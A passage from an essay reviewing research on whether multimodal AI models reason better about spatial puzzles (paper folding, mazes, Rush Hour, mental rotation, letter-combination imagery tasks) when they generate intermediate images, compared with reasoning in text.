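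The fidelity scores also don't correspond directly to accuracy. If the verbal version answered about 60% of the questions correctly while almost none of its grids were right, it must often have reached the answer from a partly wrong grid or without relying on the grid. The questions have four options, so guessing accounts for some of this. Wu and colleagues measured fidelity before reinforcement learning and accuracy after it, because the training sometimes made the model write grids in an invalid format. The fidelity results are good evidence that BAGEL was bad at writing exact grids, but weaker evidence about whether a grid is a bad way to represent a stack of cubes.

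### A hidden map of the maze

In mazes, the implicit version did slightly better than the versions that wrote coordinates or drew their intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model was tracking its position internally and used probes to test this.

The researchers replaced every coordinate in the written solutions with a placeholder and recorded the model's internal vector at each placeholder, layer by layer. For each layer, they trained a small neural network on 80% of the vectors to predict the row and column, then tested it on the rest. With five rows and five columns, random guessing would be right 20% of the time for each.

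The probe did no better than guessing on a BAGEL with random weights. It did better on the ordinary BAGEL, especially in the middle layers, although that model had not yet been trained on these mazes. After the model was fine-tuned on solutions with hidden coordinates, the probe was almost perfect. The model had learned to represent its position even though no training example stated it.

The comparison with random weights shows that the probe could not recover the position from just any network's response to the text. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model used this representation to choose its moves. An experimenter could test that by altering the represented position and seeing whether the next move changed accordingly.

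This result is hard to fit into a simple contrast between reasoning in words and reasoning in pictures. The model wrote only words, yet it had an internal record of a location that did not appear in its text. Such a record does not obviously fit Paivio's theory, and models could also rely partly on such records for harder spatial tasks. Wu and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and hope to compare the internal representations of VLMs and UMMs. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether BAGEL's training in making pictures contributed to this record.

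### Was the text version simply weak?

BAGEL's training heavily emphasizes making pictures, which could have damaged its ability to reason in words. Wu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM built on the same Qwen2.5 language model, on the same implicit and verbal solutions. On paper folding, cube projection and manipulation, Qwen2.5-VL did about as well as BAGEL did in text, and worse than BAGEL did with drawings.

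The researchers also considered whether the text versions needed more training. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful attempts at a problem more likely. The models made 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked the final answers. Accuracy improved on all three tasks for every type of solution, but the gap between drawing and text remained.

This stage directly rewarded only the written part of BAGEL's solutions, and a penalty kept its drawing close to what it had learned before. The version that drew still improved, so it must have become better at choosing what to draw, interpreting the drawings or doing the remaining steps in words. Counting was one obvious weakness, since a model could unfold the paper correctly and then miscount the holes.

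These two checks make it unlikely that the gap comes from damage to BAGEL's language ability or from slightly too little training. But they cover only three of the seven tasks, and both start from the same written solutions. If those solutions used a poor method, switching models or adding practice would not necessarily lead to a better method.

### What the comparison leaves out

Wu and colleagues did not train a verbal version for ball tracking or manipulation. They considered it inappropriate because models struggle to locate objects by coordinates and do the arithmetic without tools. Their appendix reports no verbal version for the real-world questions either, and they consider text ill-suited to describing a whole new view of a room. On these tasks, the experiment therefore shows only that drawing beat keeping no record of the situation. The hypothesis concerns whether drawing would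 also beat a written record, which the experiment assumes rather than tests.

A written record of the ball's path can be short. Suppose the ball is in a box 10 units wide and 6 high, starts at (2, 3), and moves one unit to the right for each unit down. It reaches the floor at (5, 0). Without a right-hand wall, it would then reach the top at $x = 5 + 6 = 11$. The wall is at 10, so the ball bounces back by the extra unit and reaches the top at 9. The solver then only has to check which hole is there. A small model may well misread the starting point or the angle, but it could also misread them before drawing the path.

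For manipulation, a list such as "the grey cylinder is behind the yellow cuboid and to its left" would also have been a reasonable comparison. The experiment could have tested whether such a list becomes ambiguous after several changes.

Some of the text solutions may also have been unusually poor training examples. To produce training data for the real-world questions, Wu and colleagues ran a model that used BAGEL to draw new views, then had Gemini filter and rewrite the results. One printed answer from the implicit version includes a plan to turn left, followed by "this new view shows a desk and a window", although the model drew no such view. The model seems to have learned to write as if it were looking at pictures, which would make it more likely to invent their contents. A text method designed to work without drawings might have done better.

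Each score also comes from a version of BAGEL trained for that one task, so the experiment does not show that a model with a general ability to draw will draw the right image at the right time. Without task-specific training, drawing may lower performance. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) reports that BAGEL scored lower with generated images than without them on all five of its chart, logic, visual-search and cross-modal tasks.

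Finally, training on correct intermediate pictures could have improved the model even if it never needed to look at its own drawings. To draw a half-unfolded sheet, it has to learn how the sheet changes, and that knowledge might also improve its written reasoning. One control is to train the model with pictures and then remove them during the test. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) did this with a counting task. When a solution had three pictures, the model scored 64% with them and 56% without them. When it had seven, the model scored 60% with them and 66% without them. Training with pictures had helped the model, but using many of them during the test lowered its score.

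*VBVR-Pro* (2026) reached a different conclusion for a model trained on other visual problems. Removing an intermediate picture, or covering it with strong noise, made the later steps worse. The paper concludes that such pictures are a better training signal and that the model also uses them as it reasons. Drawing can evidently help in both ways, and Wu and colleagues do not report a test of how much each contributed to BAGEL's gains.

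### Workspace or knowledge

BAGEL did better on several tasks when it could draw, as the workspace reading predicts. But the drawings could have helped either by storing the results of earlier steps or by giving BAGEL access to visual knowledge it could not put into words. The second explanation is closer to the knowledge reading.

Some of the evidence favours the second explanation. In one paper-folding example, BAGEL's written reasoning about which holes to reflect is wrong, but the picture that follows shows the sheet correctly, so the picture can't be just a record of that reasoning. The part of BAGEL that draws seems to contain its own information about how paper unfolds, although some of this could come from the 2,357 training examples.

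BAGEL had learned to generate pictures and video frames on an enormous scale, yet it reasoned no better in text than Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM built on the same language model. If learning to predict visual data improved spatial reasoning in general, BAGEL should have done better. The two models also differ in their encoders and training data, so a disadvantage from one difference could have hidden an advantage from another. Still, the result counts against the version of the knowledge reading in which a model can use what it learned from predicting visual data while replying in text alone.

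The tasks where drawing didn't help don't separate the explanations either. In *World Models and Human-like Reasoning*, a talk about the paper, Wu (2026) attributed the lack of improvement on mazes and Sokoban to two causes: words are enough to keep track of the state, and models already know how to use discrete coordinates because such puzzles are commonly described that way. Mazes are easy to describe and familiar in text, while folded paper is hard to describe and familiar in pictures. The experiment would need tasks that don't combine these properties in the same way, such as ones that are easy to describe but unfamiliar in text.

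One such task could use shapes that are hard to describe and change according to an invented rule that no video has shown. If drawing helped as much there as with folded paper, its value as a workspace would better explain the benefit. If drawing didn't help until the model had seen thousands of examples of the new rule, prior visual knowledge would explain most of the benefit seen with folded paper.

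## Models that can make images but do not reason better with them

If models reason badly about space because they have no visual workspace, giving them one should help. BAGEL did better on several tasks when it drew, but only after Wu and colleagues had trained it on correct drawings for each task. Other researchers have since tested models that can draw but have not had this training, and in most of these tests drawing made no difference or lowered accuracy.

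### Puzzles designed to favour pictures

Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MENTISOCULI*, set models five kinds of puzzle that people tend to solve by picturing them:

- **Form Board:** choose the pieces that together fill a silhouette.
- **Hinge Folding:** work out how far to turn each hinge in a chain of shapes so that the chain forms a silhouette.
- **Paper Fold:** solve a version of the paper-folding task that Wu and colleagues used.
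- **Rush Hour:** move cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park.
- **Sliding Puzzle:** slide the tiles of a scrambled photograph back into place.

Each puzzle has five levels of difficulty, which require one to five steps, with 30 examples at each level. The designers avoided layouts that are easy to put into words. In Rush Hour, for example, the cars stand at odd angles instead of on a grid.

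The best model was Gemini 3 Pro, which answers in text. Except on Form Board, no other model reliably beat chance even at Level 1, and at Level 5 every model was at or below chance. The versions of Gemini that drew their intermediate steps often did worse than the versions that only wrote. Two video models never beat chance on Rush Hour, where they had to show the cars moving. One of them, Veo 3.1, cost $3.20 per puzzle, more than 60,000 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash answering in text.

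With 30 puzzles per level, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so a small benefit from drawing could have gone unnoticed, but a large one should have shown up in at least one of the five tasks. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 could solve Rush Hour from exact coordinates in text, so a lack of planning ability does not explain the failures on that task.

Five doctoral students, including two who co-wrote the study, also tried Rush Hour, with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved more than 60% of the puzzles at Level 5. Gemini 3 did about as well as people would have done with 5 to 10 seconds per puzzle. People took longer over harder puzzles, but Gemini 3 used no more tokens at Level 5 than at Level 3.

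Thinking for longer on harder puzzles is evidently not enough to solve them, although models did sometimes score below chance because they proposed too few moves. GPT-5.1 solved hardly any more puzzles when it used 13 times as many tokens. When Gemini 2.5 was given correct pictures, its token use rose almost exactly in line with people's response times, yet it solved fewer of the hardest puzzles than Gemini 3.

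### Drawing badly and reading badly

A model can fail to benefit from drawing in two ways. It can draw the wrong picture, which Zeller and colleagues call a generation error, or fail to use a correct picture, which they call an interpretation error. Oracle images, which the experimenters supply, help to separate the two. Let $A_{\text{text}}$ be a model's accuracy without pictures, $A_{\text{own}}$ its accuracy with its own pictures, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ its accuracy with oracle images. Then

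$$A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{text}} = (A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{text}}) - (A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{own}}).$$

The first bracket is how much correct pictures improve the model's accuracy, and the second is how much accuracy it loses by using its own drawings instead. If the first bracket is close to zero, better drawing will not help, because either the model cannot use the pictures or they add no information useful for the task.

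The models often made errors when generating images: cars vanished, extra exits appeared, and mistakes in one image carried over to the next. Giving them correct "oracle" images therefore helped, but by very different amounts across tasks. With these images, the Gemini models that can draw scored well above their text-only counterparts on Form Board but only matched them on Hinge Folding and Paper Fold. On the other tasks, the models did not reliably beat chance even with correct images. Showing the images one step at a time instead of all at once made little difference.

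GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL, which answer only in text, gained significantly more from oracle images than the models that can generate images. A model that can produce images therefore does not necessarily reason better from them.

Zeller and colleagues found a similar separation within single models. They worked out the moves a model drew in Rush Hour and compared them with the moves it wrote. Even at the easiest level, about half of the puzzles a model solved were solved only in its drawings or only in its text. Two unrelated solvers who each got two-thirds of the puzzles right would overlap about as little. The drawings were correct more often at Level 1, and the text was from Level 2 onwards. Gemini 3's image model wrote correct solutions almost twice as often as Gemini 2.5's, but its drawings and text differed on a larger share of puzzles.

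### A grid with coordinates

*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with a different kind of picture. Its benchmark, VGAU-Diag, has six planning tasks with 100 puzzles each, divided into easy, medium and hard. Models must give a complete solution, which a program checks, so they cannot do well by guessing among options.

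For the main visual aid, the model draws a copy of the puzzle with a grid and coordinates over it once, then reasons in text. In another condition, it draws the new situation after every move. The table shows results on the easy puzzles for Nano Banana 2, a Google image-generation model that was the strongest of the models that draw.

| Task | Text only | Own grid | Correct grid | Own picture after each move |
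|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a way through a maze | 35% | 55% | 85% | 10% |
| Push boxes onto targets (Sokoban) | 20% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| List the letters along a path | 25% | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Connect matching pairs (Onet) | 35% | 70% | 100% | 15% |
| Clear a way for a parked car | 10% | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| Slide blocks to free one of them (Klotski) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Average | 22.5% | 45% | 72.5% | 15% |

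Drawing a grid doubled the model's average score. By the formula above, a correct grid added 50 points, but mistakes in the model's own grids reduced that gain by 27.5 points. Drawing every move lowered the average score.

The open models that can draw solved almost no medium or hard puzzles in any condition, and most of them did badly on easy ones even with a correct grid. BAGEL, for example, rose from 0% to 40% on Onet but stayed at 0% on Sokoban. Leading commercial VLMs gained much more from a correct grid. Qwen3.6-Plus went from 0% to 98% on hard mazes.

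Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for models that draw is understanding pictures, not producing them. They point out that an open model did worse with its own grid than with a correct one in only 12 of 48 comparisons. But in more than half of the comparisons both scores were zero, and if a model never solves a puzzle, we can't tell how much its bad drawing lowers its score. LongCat-Next, one of the few open models that could use the grids, solved 60% of easy mazes with correct grids and 20% with its own, so bad drawing was clearly a problem for that model too.

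Better evidence for their conclusion comes from a test that gave the same pictures to Qwen models of increasing size. With correct grids, accuracy on easy puzzles was 0% for the smallest model, 40% for the next, 85% for the one after that, and 100% for the two largest. The difference must therefore come from the models' ability to use the pictures. Plausible but wrong pictures lowered accuracy. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 70% with text alone, 60% when the picture was random noise, and 15% when the grid belonged to another puzzle.

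These results are questionable evidence that imagery helps. The grid gives each place a name, which makes the puzzle easier to put into words, but it adds no information about where the walls are or what happens when something moves. Pictures of the situation after each move most resemble mental images, and they helped much less, even when correct. On hard mazes, Qwen3.6-Plus solved none with such pictures and 92% when the same pictures also had a grid. GPT-5.4 solved 74% with text alone, 72% with one correct grid, and none with plain pictures of each move.

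Part of that last difference comes from the procedure, which makes the model commit to one move at a time, while in text it can plan the whole route first. But the grid had a large effect even when nothing else changed. This fits the earlier finding that VLMs match things across pictures far better when those things have familiar names. Testing a grid without numbers would show how much of the benefit comes from the names and how much from the lines.

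Zhu and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of testing step-by-step drawing. The software looked up the length of the shortest solution and made the model take exactly that many steps, which gave away part of the answer. The model Show-o2 solved 56.6% of the easy parking puzzles under this procedure, but none when its own output determined when to stop. Some gains credited to drawing in earlier studies may also have come from giving the model the number of steps.

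### Choosing what to draw

The tests so far specified what kind of picture the model should make. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, a November 2026 study from Princeton and Meta, a VLM first had to say what picture would help. An image generator then drew it, and the VLM answered with both the original and the new picture in view.

Across 13 combinations of VLM and generator and ten tasks, the extra picture lowered accuracy in 106 of 130 comparisons, and the average drop overall was 3.7 points. In a sample of the failures, the VLM had asked for an unhelpful picture in 66% of cases, the generator had drawn the picture badly in 28%, and the mistake was in the final answer in 6%. Choosing the picture is therefore a third source of error, which tests with oracle images cannot detect because the experimenters make the choice.

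The largest losses came on V*, a benchmark about small objects in detailed photographs. When the VLM's output called for a close-up, 72% of answers were correct with a crop of the original photograph and 51% with a redrawn version of the same region. The generator had replaced real detail with invented detail. In tasks like this, the original photograph already contains the answer, so a new picture can add little and may remove important detail.

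Pictures consistently helped with only one kind of question, whether an object would fit in a given place. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 13 combinations, by up to 23.8 points. A control experiment with one combination suggests that much of its gain may have come from writing down what to look for, even though a question about a scene that does not exist yet looks like a good case for a visual workspace. That combination gained 8.9 points in the main experiment. With the VLM's written request held constant, adding the picture raised accuracy by only 1.9 points (95% interval −5.7 to 8.6).

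### A tool for turning objects

In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Sergio Hayashi and Nina Hirata avoided image-generation errors by connecting GPT-5.2 to a program that stored exact three-dimensional models of small stacks of cubes. GPT-5.2 could send a command such as "left:30" and receive a correct picture of the turned object. It had to decide which of three stacks could not be a rotated version of a fourth. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and people score about 79%.

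GPT-5.2 got 50% right without the tool and between 50% and 62.5% with it, over ten runs. When the researchers suggested turning each stack through a full circle and looking for a matching view, it scored 52.5%. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5% when the tool could also return every stack to the same standard orientation. The model could therefore compare the stacks once they were lined up, but could not work out how to line them up itself.

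According to its written reasoning, the model used the tool to look at a stack from several sides, described the stack's structure in words (for example, a flat square of four cubes with a fifth attached below one corner), and compared the descriptions. It never turned one stack until it looked like another.

Hayashi and Hirata then tested the abilities that such a method would need. They showed GPT-5.2 pictures of an object before and after a 15-degree turn in each of six directions, and it named the direction correctly once. When the object had turned down, the model answered "up" because the top was visible. When asked to turn one view until it matched another, it succeeded in 14 of 80 cases. They also asked four image-generating models to draw an object after a 30-degree turn, and all four returned essentially the original picture.

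VGGT, a smaller model trained to work out camera positions, found the right rotation in 41 of the 80 cases. Like GPT-5.2, it is a transformer, so the architecture does not prevent a model from learning this, and training seems the more likely cause.

These results count strongly against the simplest version of the workspace reading, because the model had an accurate workspace and gained little from it. But they come mainly from one model on 40 problems, and the researchers wrote their instructions with that model in mind. The tool also required a skill that other tools do not. OpenAI's o3 succeeded with software that rotated flat letters, but flat letters can turn in only two directions.

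Hayashi and Hirata call the deficit "functional aphantasia" and stress that they mean it as a metaphor. The metaphor fits the human evidence poorly, since Kay and colleagues found people with aphantasia more accurate than controls at mental rotation.

### Drawing what it cannot describe

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, found that a model can draw something correctly from memory but fail to describe it correctly. They asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the checks on a list of details, and the descriptions failed about 45%. For a Harry Potter poster, the model drew the sword in Harry's hand but wrote that he was holding a wand.

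The 45% figure depends partly on how the researchers made the list. They added a check for every major invented detail from a first round of answers, such as a character who is not on the poster. In the final test, these details appeared only in the descriptions. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT-5 uses the same network to draw and to write.

Aerni and colleagues got cleaner evidence from two open models. They trained the models to draw 600 fictional people from their names, and changed only the language model's weights, so whatever the models learned had to be stored there. The models then drew the right hair, eyes and accessories for each name, but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features.

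In another experiment, the models learned invented words for shapes, colours, patterns and places in a picture, and could draw combinations they had never seen. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its drawings. But when asked in words which place the invented word for a place referred to, it was right less than 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

In Paivio's terms, this resembles a referential connection that is missing only from picture to name, since the name reliably leads to the picture. Paivio's timings of naming and imagining suggest that the two directions develop together in people. In the trained models, however, how well a model drew a feature did not predict how well it could describe it.

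The training may explain this, since it had the models produce pictures from names but never descriptions from names. Aerni and colleagues compare the result to the "reversal curse", in which language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. Paivio thought that people acquire referential connections through experience, so a model that lacks a connection it was never trained to make does not necessarily differ from people in its basic design.

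Modal aphasia is the best evidence in this group of studies that drawing could be useful. Aerni and colleagues suggest that a model that can place something correctly in a picture, but can't describe its position in words, might draw the picture, examine it, and then answer. This would work only if the model could interpret its own drawing, and many of the models above failed to do that.

### Training models to use their pictures

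Some models do learn to benefit from drawing. In *ThinkMorph*, Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three copies of BAGEL on about 24,000 questions. One copy learned from written solutions, one from pictures, and one from solutions that combined the two. The pictures showed a path drawn over a maze, a reassembled jigsaw, or a box around the relevant part of a photograph or chart.

| Task | BAGEL before training | Text | Pictures | Both |
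|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.8% | 49.2% | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| Jigsaws like those in training | 35.0% | 63.5% | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Jigsaws of a different kind | 67.3% | 68.7% | 47.3% | 73.3% |
| Small objects in photographs (V*) | 55.5% | 56.0% | 58.6% | 63.9% |
| Charts | 62.1% | 81.7% | 73.1% | 79.8% |

Combining text and pictures worked best on every task except charts, where the text already contained the numbers the model needed. Its lead over the next best method averaged 5.3 points on the first four tasks.

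The 37-point lead over text on mazes is surprising, since Wu and colleagues found that drawing did not help the same base model solve mazes. The written solutions probably account for much of the difference. Wu and colleagues used exact coordinates, while Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to solve each maze step by step. The pictures were also used differently. In *ThinkMorph*, a single drawing shows the complete path, so the model has to solve the maze to draw it, and the text afterwards is only a list of the moves.

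A follow-up shows how much depends on training. In *ThinkMorph-SSL*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) first made an untrained BAGEL draw while it answered 500 spatial questions. Its accuracy fell from 47.4% to 41.2%. Replacing its drawings with correct ones raised accuracy to 42.0%, still lower than when it didn't draw at all.

The researchers then trained BAGEL in two stages, first to restore scrambled, rotated or damaged pictures and describe the result, and then on about 180,000 worked solutions with pictures. Average accuracy rose by 11.3 points on twelve benchmarks, and by 17.9 points on those that require imagining unseen views.

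The second figure overstates the improvement because it compares the trained model with BAGEL reasoning at length in text, which often reached its length limit before giving an answer. When BAGEL answered immediately, it scored 36.4% on the same four benchmarks, 6.9 points below the trained model's 43.3%. Almost all of that difference came from MindCube, which resembles some of the training tasks. On two of the other benchmarks, the trained model did slightly worse than BAGEL answering immediately.

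*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) describes another model that draws and reports that its generated images can support its reasoning. The model did better than Nano-Banana-Pro and GPT-Image-2 on a benchmark of reasoning through pictures. Both of those models also generate images, so the ranking does not show that drawing is better than reasoning in words.

### Pictures that stay inside the model

A model could also keep its intermediate pictures as internal vectors, without turning them into pixels. Mirage, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. At certain points it stops generating text and feeds a few of its own internal vectors, called latent tokens, back in as input. The first stage of training requires these vectors to match a compressed version of a correct intermediate picture, and the second stage drops that requirement.

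Models that reason with latent visual tokens have improved on several benchmarks, but the tokens may not be responsible. Zeller and colleagues trained Mirage on 1,000 Rush Hour puzzles and trained the same base model on text solutions alone. Averaged over the five levels, the version with latent tokens scored 56.7% and the text version scored 58.7%. A similar method, Latent Sketchpad, scored 33.3% with latent tokens and 42.0% without them. Training on Rush Hour improved performance, but the latent tokens added no measurable benefit.

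Li, Chen and colleagues tested directly whether models use these vectors in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026). In a related model called Monet, they replaced every latent token with the same fixed vector, and accuracy changed by no more than 1 point on three benchmarks. Most such changes made little difference to Mirage either. The latent tokens also barely varied from one question to another. They then trained a model on the same data as Monet, but with written descriptions of what each intermediate picture showed. This model beat Monet by 4.0 and 4.9 points on two benchmarks.

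*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem largely to the training data. The intermediate pictures are usually close-ups of the original, so a model can learn to answer without them. To test this, the researchers made a task with a useful intermediate picture. The model saw a shape and a rotated copy of it, then had to apply the same rotation to a different shape and choose the result from four options. The intermediate picture showed the rotation.

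The model scored 86% when given latent tokens made from the correct picture. With tokens it generated itself, it scored 33%, about the same as a version trained with meaningless placeholders (34%) and not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Correct tokens therefore raised the score by 52 points over placeholders, but the model lost that entire gain because it could not produce them itself. The untrained BAGEL had the opposite problem, since it could not use correct pictures when it had them.

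*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) repeated the test with a stronger method, whose latent tokens covered both the whole image and the parts relevant to the question. The tokens' contents still did not work as a visual memory.

### Why the results differ

The effect of training is clearest on V*, where two studies used the same base model, BAGEL. In *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, BAGEL's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 47.6% when it drew without special training. In *ThinkMorph*, a copy trained on text and pictures scored about 8 points higher than one trained only on text. The copy trained on both had also learned to draw a box around the object, which is safer than drawing a new version of the scene.

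Whether making a picture helps depends partly on the task. A reassembled jigsaw or a demonstrated rotation shows a relation that is not obvious in the original, whereas a redrawn chart or photograph can at best repeat what the model already has. Difficulty also matters, because harder puzzles usually need more pictures, each of which can introduce an error, and because a model has to be fairly good at a task before a hint can help it.

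Oracle images and Hayashi and Hirata's tool removed most of the errors only when the pictures also made the problem easier to read, for example by adding coordinates or lining up the objects, or when the model had already trained on pictures of the same kind. This suggests that the lack of a visual workspace is at most part of the problem. A workspace may still be necessary for some problems, but a model must also be able to choose what to put in it and use the result.

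It is hard to predict whether stronger models will do better. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen models made much better use of correct grids. But in *Can image generation help visual reasoning?*, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest text-only scores on eight of the ten tasks and lost the most from added pictures, 6.9 points on average. A model that already answers well in text has fewer errors for a picture to fix and more correct answers that a wrong picture could change.

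## Spatial problems that models solve in text

Most of the models that drew their intermediate steps gained little from doing so, which would be less surprising if the problems did not need pictures. Several models can now solve, using only text, problems that psychologists have used to study mental imagery.

### Letters that turn into an umbrella

A capital D turned 90 degrees to the left, with a capital J attached to the bottom, looks like an umbrella. In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989) used imagined combinations like this to test whether people can discover something new in a mental image.

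In 1985, Chambers and Reisberg tested whether people can reinterpret a mental image, using ambiguous drawings such as the duck-rabbit, which looks like either animal. Participants who had seen one animal never found the other in their mental image, but they did find it when they drew the figure from memory and looked at their drawing. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image is already an interpretation, with no uninterpreted shape left to inspect.

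Finke and colleagues gave spoken instructions instead of a drawing, so participants could not have noticed the final object while looking at a picture. In one experiment, 12 students worked through six sequences of three steps and guessed the object after each step. No guesses were correct after the first step, and only 3 of 72 were correct after the second, all for an hourglass that needed one more turn. The students' drawings showed that they had imagined the right shape in 48 of the 72 trials, and they named the intended object in 23 of those. In the sequence that produced an umbrella, eleven students imagined the right shape and ten of them recognised it.

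The meaning of "J attached to a sideways D" doesn't imply an umbrella. The resemblance depends on the shape, so the students must have kept information about the shape and not only the names of its parts. Many researchers concluded that the task requires picture-like images. Slezak, in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, questions the experiments' methods and thinks the duck-rabbit results still challenge the pictorial theory.

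Even if the experiments are sound, they rule out only descriptions that leave out the shape. A more precise description can also lead to the umbrella. Suppose the straight side of the D runs from (0, −1) to (0, 1) and its curve reaches furthest right at (1, 0). A quarter turn to the left moves each point $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. The straight side now runs from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the curve peaks at (0, 1). This is a dome with a flat base, and the J adds a stem with a hook at the end. Anyone who has read a description of an umbrella could probably recognize one from these details.

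### Models that did better than people

In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave this task to language models. They used 12 of the original sequences and wrote 48 new ones, with two to four steps each. One new sequence combines an S, a C, a horizontal line and a D into a computer mouse. They also tested 100 adults, who each heard 15 of the 60 sequences and could replay the recordings but not draw.

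Because many of the shapes have more than one reasonable name, McCarty and Morales had 376 other people rate how well each answer described a picture of the intended shape, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The raters gave high marks to literal answers, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. To correct for this, the raters' scores were averaged with McCarty and Morales's own, although McCarty and Morales knew the intended answers.

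| Participants | Average score | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 | Higher |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 | Higher |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 | Higher |
| o3 | 3.13 | No significant difference after correction |
| People | 2.85 | |
| o3, generating images | 2.77 | No significant difference |
| o4-mini | 2.66 | No significant difference |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 | No significant difference |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 | Lower |
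| Qwen 3 | 1.58 | Lower |

McCarty and Morales also count o3 among the models that beat people, but its lead was not significant by their own standard. They made 18 comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so they lowered the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$ to $0.05/18 \approx 0.0028$. The result for o3 was $p = 0.0067$. The other three leads pass the stricter test, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead is a little over half a standard deviation.

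Models did better when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5 averaged 2.04 with minimal reasoning, 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high, although the gain from medium to high was not statistically significant. When o3 had to generate and then modify an image at each step, its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77, and extra reasoning no longer helped. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same with and without images, but both scored so low that they had little room to decline.

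These results count against the workspace reading, at least for simple shapes. If a model had to make and change images to solve such problems, the models that only wrote text should have failed, and o3 should have improved when it could draw. Everything before the answer is also in words, so a model cannot fail by misreading a picture.

It is less clear how the models did it. McCarty and Morales think the best explanation is reasoning in a language-like format, but they could not look inside the commercial models. They infer from the low cost of the answers that the models were not generating hidden images. The models could still have tracked a shape in internal vectors, much as BAGEL tracked its position in a maze without writing it down. McCarty and Morales mention a related possibility, that the models have something like spatial imagery without object imagery.

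A model might also guess the object from the list of parts. Finke and colleagues checked for this by asking for a guess after each step, but McCarty and Morales asked only for the final answer. They argue that nobody could have published their new sequences before, and that models that had memorised the answers to the 12 old ones might be expected to solve them all, which no model did. This makes memorisation unlikely, but a good guesser could still do fairly well on some sequences. Running the models on the same parts without the instructions for arranging them would show how well.

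The comparison with people is not quite even, because the models could write down every intermediate step, while the people had to keep the shape in mind. *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* (McCarty and Morales, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that models and people made very different patterns of mistakes on many of the sequences. Different models tended to give the same answer, whereas people's answers varied more and often received higher ratings individually. Similar averages therefore do not show that people and models used similar methods.

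The human results raise doubts about whether the task requires visual imagery. People with more vivid imagery did not do better; the correlation was −0.17 and not significant. The one participant with the lowest possible imagery score had the fifth-highest result of the 100. This is only one person, but the result fits the studies in which people with aphantasia rotated shapes accurately.

### What the letter task leaves open

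A model that solves the task in text may still have learned from pictures what letters and umbrellas look like. OpenAI and Google probably trained all of the winning models on images, since these models accept images as input. Their success therefore does not show that text alone is enough to learn the shapes. It is also weak evidence for or against the knowledge reading, which holds that models lack knowledge they can learn only by predicting visual data.

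The best test of that would be a strong model that had never seen an image. The open models came closest to providing this test, but they all did badly. Qwen 3, which takes only text, scored 1.58, and Qwen 3 VL, which also takes images, scored 1.99, a difference that was not significant ($p = 0.109$). Because both scores were near the minimum of 1, the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit from visual training. Even a clear difference would not have been conclusive, because Qwen 3 VL learned to interpret images rather than predict them.

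### Coordinates in place of a picture

Paper folding shows how much spatial reasoning can be done in a short text. A square sheet has sides of length 1 and one corner at (0, 0). Someone folds the right half over the left along the line $x = 0.5$, then folds the top half down along $y = 0.5$ and punches a hole through all four layers at (0.3, 0.2).

To find the holes, undo the folds in reverse order. Unfolding along $y = 0.5$ adds a mirror image of the hole at the same distance above the crease, so its height is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. There are now holes at (0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8). Unfolding along $x = 0.5$ mirrors both of them to $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. The open sheet has four holes:

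$$(0.3,\ 0.2), \quad (0.3,\ 0.8), \quad (0.7,\ 0.2), \quad (0.7,\ 0.8).$$

Other folds need only slightly different rules. A crease at $x = c$ moves a hole from $x$ to $2c - x$, and a crease along the diagonal $y = x$ swaps the two coordinates. If the crease is off-centre, the solver also has to check that there is paper on both sides. With a crease at $x = 0.7$, for example, a punch at $x = 0.5$ makes a second hole at 0.9. A punch at $x = 0.3$ makes only one hole, because the second would be at 1.1, which is off the sheet.

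Each fold can at most double the number of holes, so a single punch after four folds leaves no more than 16. The written solutions that Wu and colleagues used for a sheet with four folds contain 640 table entries. A list of the holes would be much shorter, even though it would also need to record each hole's shape and orientation, since the holes in their task vary in shape. Part of the advantage they found for drawing may therefore come from the notation they chose for text.

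Zeller and colleagues tested current models on a harder transcription. In their Rush Hour puzzles, a red car has to get out of a crowded car park. They converted each puzzle into numbers giving the size of the car park, the position of the exit, and each car's centre, length, width, angle and direction of movement. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved these versions about as often as people solved the picture versions.

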